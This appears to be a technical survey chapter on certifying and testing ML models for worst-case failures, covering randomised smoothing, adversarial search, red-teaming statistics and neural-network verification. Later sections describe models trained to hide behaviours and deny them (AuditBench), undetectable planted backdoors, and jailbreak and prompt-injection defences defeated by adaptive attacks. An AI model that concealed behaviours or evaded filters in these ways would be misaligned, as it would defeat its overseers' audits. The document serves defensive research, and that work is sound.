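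The successful examples work because each has a *witness set*, a set of points around x whose answers are enough to determine, for every classifier in the class, whether the answer changes anywhere in the neighbourhood. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a finite witness set exists if every way the answer can change includes one of finitely many smallest changes. In the diamond, the smallest changes are those that affect a single corner. The certificate again depends on the assumed function class, but the class now needs to limit the model's behaviour only near the tested inputs.

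### How many queries an attacker needs

A tester who looks for failures near given inputs has the same task as an attacker. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the distribution of inputs, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. The attacker queries the classifier and then fixes a rule for changing each input by at most a set distance. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can, with 99% probability over the training data, cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the classifier would allow.

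They derive a lower bound by counting. An attacker who gets q yes/no answers can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule succeeds against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs 2^q × s to be at least 0.99, so

q ≥ log₂(0.99/s).

If s is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If s is 2^−1000, the minimum is 1,000.

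A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the answer of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke show that, for such a classifier on a task where the inputs lie on two parallel line segments, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples to come within a certain factor of the best possible attack. The classifier's output at each point depends only on nearby examples, so querying one part of the segments gives little information about the rest. For networks whose neurons square their inputs, on a task with data on spheres in d dimensions, the lower bound on the number of queries is proportional to d.

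These bounds apply to finding failures, but estimating how common failures are can be easier. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the input distribution could train similar classifiers and measure their typical adversarial loss without querying the target, but a black-box tester usually knows neither the algorithm nor the distribution.

### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomised smoothing removes the need to know the function class by changing the classifier. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for it when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the method can certify. It works as follows:

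1. Start with any classifier f and an input x. To each number in x, add an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and query f on the result.
2. Define a new classifier, g, whose answer at x is the one f gives most often over all possible draws of the noise.
3. From a sample of noisy queries, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that answer.
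4. If p is above 1/2, g gives the same answer at every input less than σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in straight-line distance.

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

To derive the radius, suppose that f answers "cat" on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, and that somebody moves x by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. We need the lowest probability of "cat" that any f could have in the new cloud, given its probability in the old one. The worst f puts its other answers where the new cloud is densest relative to the old, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. This f therefore answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else on the other side. For the old probability to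 be p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ beyond the new centre, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, so the probability of "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and an answer with a probability above 1/2 must be the most common one.

The proof assumes nothing about f. Smoothing supplies the Lipschitz constant that the covering argument needs and that a tester can't get from queries alone. If s(x) is the probability that f classifies a noisy copy of x as "cat", then Φ⁻¹(s(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however abruptly f changes. A narrow bump in f may remain, but it affects only the few noisy copies that land on it.

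Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common answer. Then they draw 100,000 fresh copies, count how many give that answer, and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence. Reusing the first 100 copies would bias the estimate upward, because the answer may have won that count partly by luck. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure gives no certificate.

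Suppose all n copies agree. The lower bound is then 0.001^(1/n), which for n = 100,000 is about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. This is the most that so many copies can certify, even if f gives the same answer everywhere and the true radius is infinite. More copies help only slowly:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Certified radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
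| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is about g, the smoothed classifier, and f can be wrong even at the tested input. Suppose f outputs "yes" if the adding model's sum is at least 900, and the model returns 0 for 417 + 586, so f wrongly outputs "no" for this pair. The tester adds noise with σ = 10 to both numbers and rounds them. The noisy pair is 417 + 586 again only about 0.16% of the time, and its correct sum almost never falls below 900, so f outputs "yes" on 99.84% of the noisy copies. If the tester knew that probability exactly, the certified radius would be about 29.5. The certificate is correct because g outputs "yes" at every pair within that radius, even though f outputs "no" at the tested pair.

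People benefit from the certificate only if they use g, which runs f on many noisy copies of the input for every answer. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 copies were often enough when they needed an answer but no radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, answering with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The procedure gave no answer for 12% of images with 100 copies, and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker could raise these rates by moving images close to the point where two answers are equally common.

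The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the certified ball. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, the ball around a 28 × 28 image has a radius of 3.8, which is a large change if each pixel runs from 0 to 1. But the ball fills less than one part in 10^197 of the space of all such images, so certifying the whole space this way would take more than 10^197 tested images.

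Certifying more inputs also makes a mistake more likely. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include ten wrong ones on average. Producing that many would take about a billion queries.

### The cost in accuracy

A larger σ gives larger radii but makes the noisy images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet, choosing the best σ for each radius. In the table, "certified accuracy" is the share of images that g classified correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

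| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of g | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 shades in one pixel, or of 8 shades in each of 1,000 pixels. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies cannot certify this radius, because the largest they can certify is 3.8σ, or 0.95.

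These results also required training f on noisy images. A classifier trained only on clean images may misclassify the noisy copies. A tester who receives a finished model can still smooth it, and any certificate will be valid, but often the radius will be small or there will be no certificate.

### Other ways to measure distance

Cohen and colleagues prove that a tester who knows only the probabilities at x cannot certify a radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(p). For any longer change, some f has the same probabilities at x but makes g change its answer. So the changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify from those probabilities form exactly a ball in straight-line distance.

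Straight-line distance is a poor fit for an attacker who may change every pixel slightly. If each of d numbers changes by t, the straight-line distance is t√d, so a certificate of radius R covers such changes only up to t = R/√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of only about a third of a shade per number, on a scale of 256 shades. Even a radius of 3.0, which only 12% of images reached, covers changes of only about two shades.

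Cohen and colleagues point out that images with more pixels can tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. But this only offsets the growth in √d. Making an image four times as wide and four times as high makes √d four times as large. Averaging each block of 16 pixels would cut the noise to a quarter, so σ, and with it R, could also be about four times as large, and R/√d would stay about the same.

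### Making certificates cheaper

Recent work has focused on reducing the number of queries. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write that randomized smoothing is hard to use because it requires training on noisy images and tens of thousands of queries per input. They replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities. They report that this reduces the computation per input by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices, without training on noisy images.

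Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save queries by weakening the guarantee. Their version of ordinary smoothing uses 2,000 queries per image, and at the small radius of 0.14 it certifies 70% of ImageNet images and gives the right answer on 56%. Their replacement uses one query to decide whether to approve an answer, for example by checking whether the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled inputs like those expected in use, so that on average at most a chosen share of future inputs, such as 5%, are approved even though an attacker has changed the answer.

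With this method, the share of approved images fell to 56%. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used full smoothing for the images that the quick check rejected, the share rose to 72%, with an average of 829 queries. The method needs fewer queries because it guarantees a failure rate instead of a result for each input. The check could wrongly approve the input that matters most, and the guarantee doesn't limit the rate of wrong approvals for any particular kind of input.

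### Smoothing text

Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning for text, because words are not numbers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for removing random parts of the prompt instead. *CluCERT* (2025) describes earlier work that replaced random words with a mask, and notes that smoothing is still much less common for text than for images.

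Masking gives a certificate by counting. Suppose a classifier is given only 20 randomly chosen words of a 100-word prompt, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer over all such choices. If an attacker replaces one word, 80% of the choices exclude it, so their answers can't change. The top answer's share of the vote can fall by at most 20 percentage points, so an answer with over 70% keeps its majority. With three replaced words the share can fall by 49 points, and with four by 60, so this argument can't certify more than three replaced words even if the vote is unanimous. Giving the classifier only five words at a time raises the limit to twelve, but five words are rarely enough to understand a prompt.

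Rewording a request usually changes far more words than this, so most of the rewordings Angell and colleagues tested would lie outside any such neighbourhood.

SmoothLLM is designed to protect language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the probability that at least half of the copies are harmless. With ten copies that are each harmless with probability 0.8, this probability is 99.4%.

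The proof behind a figure like 0.8 assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. For the two kinds of attack tested there, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero at some k. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimates the rate of decline from data. Both versions of the certificate depend on an assumption about the attack, whereas Cohen and colleagues' certificate holds for every change within the radius, including unanticipated ones.

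Smoothing also counts votes across a list of possible answers, but language models write their own. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images, but its guarantee covers only changes to the image, not to the question.

### From tested inputs to most inputs

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that proving a classifier stable around selected inputs doesn't prove it stable everywhere. No classifier that gives more than one answer can be stable everywhere on a continuous input space, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between two answers. But if the tested inputs are a random sample from D, the tester can bound the share of inputs that have a failure nearby.

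Cohen and colleagues' experiment gives such a bound for the smoothed classifier. They tested 500 ImageNet images, and about 49% were classified correctly and certified at radius 0.5. If we treat the images as a random sample and count the rest as failures, the adversarial loss is at most about 55%, with 95% confidence. The 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate hardly affects this figure. The bound is weak, but it requires no function class. Ashtiani and colleagues' testers need one because they must certify the classifier they are given.

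Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, proposes a guarantee for the original classifier that depends on the classifier's confidence. For each input in a random sample, he records the classifier's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest input found with a different answer. If no sampled input with a confidence of at least κ had a different answer within a distance ρ, the guarantee is that few future inputs with that much confidence will have one.

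If the tester chose κ and ρ in advance, the usual bound for random tests that find no failures would apply. But testers want to choose the best pair after seeing the results, which that bound doesn't allow for. Blohm uses a sample large enough to be an ε-net for a family of sets, which means that it contains at least one member of every set in the family whose probability is at least ε. One sample therefore works for every κ and ρ. Its required size depends on the family's VC dimension, which is only 2 here, and not on the classifier or the number of input dimensions.

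In one of his experiments, ε is about 0.36% and the sample size is 21,294. With 99% confidence, for every pair κ and ρ without a counterexample in the sample, at most 0.36% of all inputs are both that confident and that close to a different answer. If at least 5% of inputs are that confident, then at most 0.36%/0.05, or about 7.2%, of those confident inputs are that close to a different answer. For a single pair chosen in advance, the same sample would have given a bound of about 0.02% of all inputs.

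The tester can also use the sample to estimate a lower bound on a new input's distance quickly, without searching its neighbourhood. The bound is the smallest distance recorded among sampled inputs on which the model was at least as confident. It rises in steps as confidence increases, and the chance that it is wrong for a new input is at most the number of steps times ε, or 3.6% with ten steps.

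All of this assumes a way to find the nearest input that gets a different answer, which Blohm calls a robustness oracle. None of the three oracles in his experiments is a black-box method. Two analyse the network's weights, and he used them only on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The third follows the network's gradients and can miss a nearby input with a different answer, so a guarantee based on it covers only failures that the same search would find. Blohm also had too few unused images for a sample of this size, so he created more by adding slight random noise to the ones he had. His guarantees apply to images produced in that way, which may differ from those the classifier receives in use.

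## Searching for the worst case and finding nothing

Any search that covers only part of the input space, including Blohm's gradient-following oracle, can miss a failure. Testers still use such searches because a good one can find a failure in minutes that random tests would take days to find. Researchers call this adversarial testing, and companies that test language models this way often call it red-teaming.

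### Climbing towards a failure

Adversarial testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem, in which the tester uses a limited test budget to search for the input with the largest error. The largest error found is a lower bound on the worst-case error W. It equals W only if the search reached the worst input, and the tester usually can't tell whether it did.

Most searches work in rounds. The tester queries some inputs, scores the answers, and tries variations on the highest-scoring inputs. Suppose the adding model is off by 50 on 417 + 586, and the error shrinks by 1 with each step away from that pair until it reaches zero, where a step changes one of the two numbers by 1. The model gets 4,901 pairs wrong, so random testing finds a wrong answer after about 204 tests on average. The tester can then try neighbouring pairs, moving whenever the error grows, and will reach 417 + 586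 within another 200 queries. Random testing alone would take about a million tests on average to hit that pair.

The climb works because the errors grow gradually towards the worst case. Like multilevel splitting, the search needs a score that rises as it gets closer to a failure, and a single wrong pair doesn't provide one. For a classifier, the score could be its confidence in a wrong answer. For a language model, a second model might rate how close each answer comes to being harmful.

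### Learning from weaker versions of the model

Some systems either fail or don't, so a search for failures has no intermediate score to improve. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, dealt with this by learning from earlier versions of the same system. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a human-like body and failed if it fell over. Each test was one episode, starting from a random situation.

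The finished agents failed too rarely to provide much data for a search, but they had failed far more often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues used data from that earlier training to train a network that predicts how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting situation. To test a finished agent, they drew many random situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Running the predictor takes almost no compute compared with running an episode.

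| Agent | Random episodes until a failure | Guided episodes until a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Human-like body | 110,000 | 33 |

Across five agents of each kind, the guided search needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed more episodes than were used to train the agent to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

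Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose the sampling distribution for importance sampling. With this method, they needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the human-like body's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random sampling.

Uesato and colleagues say that their approach would be insufficient if the finished agent's failures were unrelated to its earlier ones. They also tried a simpler search, which reran the situations that had caused failures during training. For one of the human-like agents, the search tried every one of these situations without finding a failure, although the agent could still fail in others.

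### The missing premise

To conclude from an unsuccessful search that a model probably has no failures, a tester needs a further premise, which is that the search would probably have found a failure if there had been one. Let P be the probability of that, which we can call the search's detection power. If the probability of a failure was π before the search, then after a search that finds nothing it is

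π(1 − P) / (1 − πP).

If the prior probability of a failure, π, is 50%, an unsuccessful search with a detection power, P, of 99% lowers that probability to 1%. A search with a power of 90% lowers it to 9%, and one with a power of 50% lowers it only to 33%. If the power is 1%, the probability barely changes.

A tester can't determine P from the results of a clean search, and P also depends on the kind of failure the model has. With 10,000 queries, the climbing search is almost certain to find the sloping fault in the adding model. But if each of the million pairs is equally likely to be the only wrong one, no search with that budget has a power above 1%. Adapting the search doesn't help, because as long as every answer is correct, an adaptive search just works through a fixed list of 10,000 pairs.

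Even an enormous testing budget doesn't help with some faults. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have failing inputs that no efficient black-box tester can find.

### Measuring a search with planted faults

A tester can estimate a search's detection power by planting faults in copies of a model and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds all of 59 planted faults, the tester can be 95% confident that its power is at least 95% for faults of that kind, but any real faults may be of another kind.

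Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. Another language model then questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A judge given the answer counted the run as a success if any guess was right. This makes the task easier than a real audit, where somebody would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was correct.

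With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the target model's internal activations did worse than the best black-box tools. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The success rate across all tools averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

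Repeating the search raises its power above 35.5%, but by less than it would if every behaviour were equally easy to find. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten runs would miss a behaviour only about 1% of the time. In fact, success rates varied widely between behaviours. The investigator discovered an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it discovered a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, ten more runs would miss the bias about half the time, and repetition doesn't help with behaviours that the method can't find at all.

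Sheshadri and colleagues planted these behaviours with narrow extra training, which they note may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge during ordinary training. Nobody knows which way of planting faults best imitates the faults of future models, so they recommend testing a search on faults planted in several ways.

A search that easily finds some failure can still be bad at finding a particular one. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organisers planted trigger phrases in language models so that each trigger produced a certain malicious output, then gave participants the outputs and asked for the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that finding prompts that produced the outputs was much easier than recovering the planted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.16 for similarity to the real triggers, roughly what randomly sampled sentences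 would score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar figures, 0.17 for the best methods and 0.14 for random sentences. A developer who blocked every trigger these methods found would therefore have left most of the planted ones working.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) reports a more extreme case. Its creators trained 26 neural networks to fail at known inputs, then attacked them with strong searches and counted a planted failure as hidden only if every search missed it. Twenty-two of the networks each had at least seven hidden failures. A trained network can therefore have several known failures near particular inputs while strong searches of the same neighbourhoods find nothing. We can't infer from this how often searches miss ordinary failures, because these networks were trained to have hidden ones.

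### Watching new discoveries dry up

A tester can also plot the number of different problems found against the effort spent. If new discoveries become rare, perhaps few remain. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme made this idea precise in *STADS* (2018) by borrowing from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. In software testing, a "species" might be one path that a program can take through its instructions. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n random tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new species is

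f₁ / n.

If 20 species have appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, for example, the chance that the next test reveals a new species is about 0.2%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error, the same estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next test will, because the first error would itself be a new species.

This chance is a failure rate for whatever process generates the tests, so it doesn't bound the worst case. The estimate can also be too low. Suppose a tester of the adding model counts correct and wrong answers as two species. After 10,000 correct answers, no species has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of an error is zero. If the model is wrong only on 417 + 586, the true chance is one in a million.

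Adversarial searches add another problem because each query depends on earlier answers, so the tests aren't a random sample from a fixed distribution. A search may stop finding new failures because few remain, or because its method has found all the failures it can. Trying a different method is one way to tell which.

### Bringing in a second team

Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model and a second team, working independently, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The first team found 80% of the second team's faults, so 80% is an estimate of the share of all faults it found. Its 20 faults would then be 80% of 25. Together the teams have found 23, which leaves about two unfound.

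This calculation is too optimistic if some faults are easier for everyone to find, just as Littlewood and Strigini argued that some inputs are harder for every version of a program. Both teams will find the easy faults, and the large overlap will make their searches look more powerful than they are. If neither team finds anything, the calculation can't be done because there is no overlap.

But a second team can show that the first team's clean result was wrong, and this has happened many times. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences were meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Seven seemed robust partly because they made the network's gradients useless to the usual searches, but the failures were still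 there. With searches designed for these seven defences, Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially. The nine were all the defences at the conference that claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full access to the network, so the result can't be due to picking weak targets.

They also listed five signs that a search isn't working properly. One is that the search sometimes finds no failure even when it can change the image by any amount. Failures certainly exist then, so a working search should always find one. This tests detection power without planted faults. Another sign is that random sampling finds failures that the search missed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a search was working. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the five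 signs don't cover every case, so a search can pass all the checks and still not be working properly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported similar results for language models. The paper re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that the model reads while doing a task for someone else). Most of the defences' original evaluations had found that attacks almost never succeeded. When the searches were adapted to each defence, the success rate was above 90% for most of them, and for one it rose from 2% to 96%. Even the most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks.

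Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and sometimes gave them the filter's confidence scores, so a casual attacker would succeed less often. They argue this is the right standard because a defence has to withstand the strongest attacker. They think the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A developer who had used only that search would have found no failure in the other 31% of cases, although each had one.

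### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs are a harder target because their training already includes a long search for ways to beat them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 GPU-days. Those games should have exposed any easy ways to beat it, and the program would have learned to counter them.

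In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. With less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, they produced an opponent that won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of games. The same opponent loses to amateurs, so it was exploiting a particular weakness rather than playing better Go.

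Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate how well the best possible opponent would do against KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that a trained opponent's results give a lower bound on how well the best one would do, just as any failure found by searching gives a lower bound on the worst case.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first was to train KataGo on examples of the attack, after which the original opponent never won. But when the researchers trained that opponent further, using 8% of the computing used for the defence, its win rate went back up to 92%.

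For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of thinking per move, the program usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, so testing it only against those would have suggested that the defence worked. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, then won 81% of games against it at a superhuman setting. The third defence, building the program around a different type of network, also failed. Most of the reliable attacks exploited variations of the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found.

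### A long search that found little

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the latest version of a filter that stops its language models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in a set. They didn't find one, but they did find one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that got such answers to more than five of the eight.

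| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Latest version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The rate fell with the redesign, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. This calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although testers build on what they have learned.

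Participants in the testing programme also made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find such methods, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Later evidence also weakens the clean result for the latest version. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that one attack got past Anthropic's deployed filter on 92% to 100% of queries, depending on which of three models it protected. However, the experiment used only 25 harmful prompts, and Anthropic may have changed the filter since it withstood the 1,736 hours of earlier testing.

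### What a search can still achieve

Even if a search can't show that a model has no failures, the ones it finds are real, provided the judge is right, and developers can often fix them. Anthropic redesigned its filter because testers had found two kinds of attack that worked on the previous generation, and the redesign roughly halved the rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities. Fixing a fault lowers the failure rate by the rate at which people would have encountered it, which can matter a lot if many attackers use the same few methods. Under pass/fail scoring, however, the worst-case error stays at 1 until every fault is fixed.

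Searches also measure how much effort an attack takes. One of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness for Go programs is the amount of computing needed to train an opponent that wins. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation of Anthropic's filters, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one in the first redesign, after 100 hours.

An unsuccessful search can also quantify this. Suppose every hour of testing has the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak. After 1,736 hours without one, a tester can be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. This bound holds for attackers with about the same skill, tools and access as the testers. The outside experts who broke the two-stage version show how much those can vary.

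The effort needed to find a failure also matters less once somebody has found one, because others can copy the method. Human experts learned to beat KataGo consistently by imitating the trained opponent, without repeating the search.

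## Where the needed assumptions can come from

A team that has searched a model for months without finding a failure still needs a reason to believe that the search would have found one if it existed. That reason has to come from the model's weights, from how developers built the model, or from an argument based on engineering and experience, because more queries can't supply it.

### Calculating a limit from the weights

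We can compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L from a network's weights, but never from queries alone. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its inputs. The ReLU step, which replaces negative values with zero, never magnifies a change. A change in the network's input can therefore grow by at most the product of the layers' norms, so L is at most that product.

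For example, consider an adding model with two hidden neurons, where σ is again the ReLU step:

u = σ(3a + b), v = σ(2a), output = u − v.

The output is a + b for every allowed pair. Raising a by 1 raises u by 3 and v by 2, so one step in the input changes the hidden values by at most 5 in total. The first layer's norm is therefore 5. The output can't change by more than the hidden values do in total, so the second layer's norm is 1. This gives

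L ≤ 5 × 1 = 5.

The true L is 1 because the changes in u and v mostly cancel, which the product of norms doesn't account for. The bound is still useful, because passing one test in each ten-by-ten block of pairs would limit every error to 60.

The bound can also be much looser. The four-neuron network that gets only 417 + 586 wrong has a product of 6,002. That product doesn't prove the network has a fault, though it might prompt a tester to look more closely. If we increased the three constants that place the bump by two million each, the bump would lie outside the allowed pairs and the model would be perfect. The product would still be 6,002, because norms don't depend on the constants. Depth makes the bound looser. If every layer's norm is twice the magnification that actually occurs, the bound for a ten-layer network is 1,024 times too high.

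The method has further problems for language models. Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that the standard attention step in a transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. A small Lipschitz constant may also be undesirable, since adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the correct answer.

### Checking every case

An exact verifier uses all the weights and constants instead of one number per layer. Given a network and a region of inputs, it either proves that a stated property holds throughout the region or finds an input that violates it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier for ReLU networks, in which each neuron is either on and passes its value through, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input violates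 the property. With n neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations to check.

The faulty four-neuron adder has at most 16 activation patterns. Checking each one shows that the adder's answer for a + b is correct unless 1000a + b lies strictly between 417,585 and 417,587. The only allowed pair in that range is 417 + 586. A black-box tester might need a million tests to find this fault.

Katz and colleagues used an algorithm called Reluplex to check prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons with two possible cases each, which gives up to 2 × 10^90 combinations. Reluplex handles them by splitting a neuron into its cases only when it has to. It proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close and on a collision course. This is a worst-case guarantee for a whole region of flight situations,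 including those nobody tested.

But Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Verification is hard because logic puzzles can be turned into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems made this way. Each starts from a logical formula with true-or-false variables. A network with one hidden layer encodes the formula, so that some input produces a particular output exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A method that verified every network quickly would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

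Many real networks are easier than this worst case. The winning tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, calculates the range of values that each layer can produce. If the final range is too wide to settle a problem, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition within each problem's time limit.

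| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The original attempts to verify the collision-avoidance properties took up to several days each, and some never finished. At a 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems within about two minutes each. The 18 proofs for VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, cover only limited changes to the pixels of particular images.

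Language models are even harder to certify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that the next word predicted by GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input words, rather than to the wording itself. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of samples but allowed some false certificates, and raising it to 2 eliminated the false certificates the researchers had found. The evidence that 2 is large enough comes from finite testing, so the certificates still depend on an assumption that the weights don't establish.

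Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition's organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, for 94 such answers. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues note that this set of problems may not reveal false proofs, because its designers had removed most cases with known failures. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run networks, which leaves a gap between the proof and the running network. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

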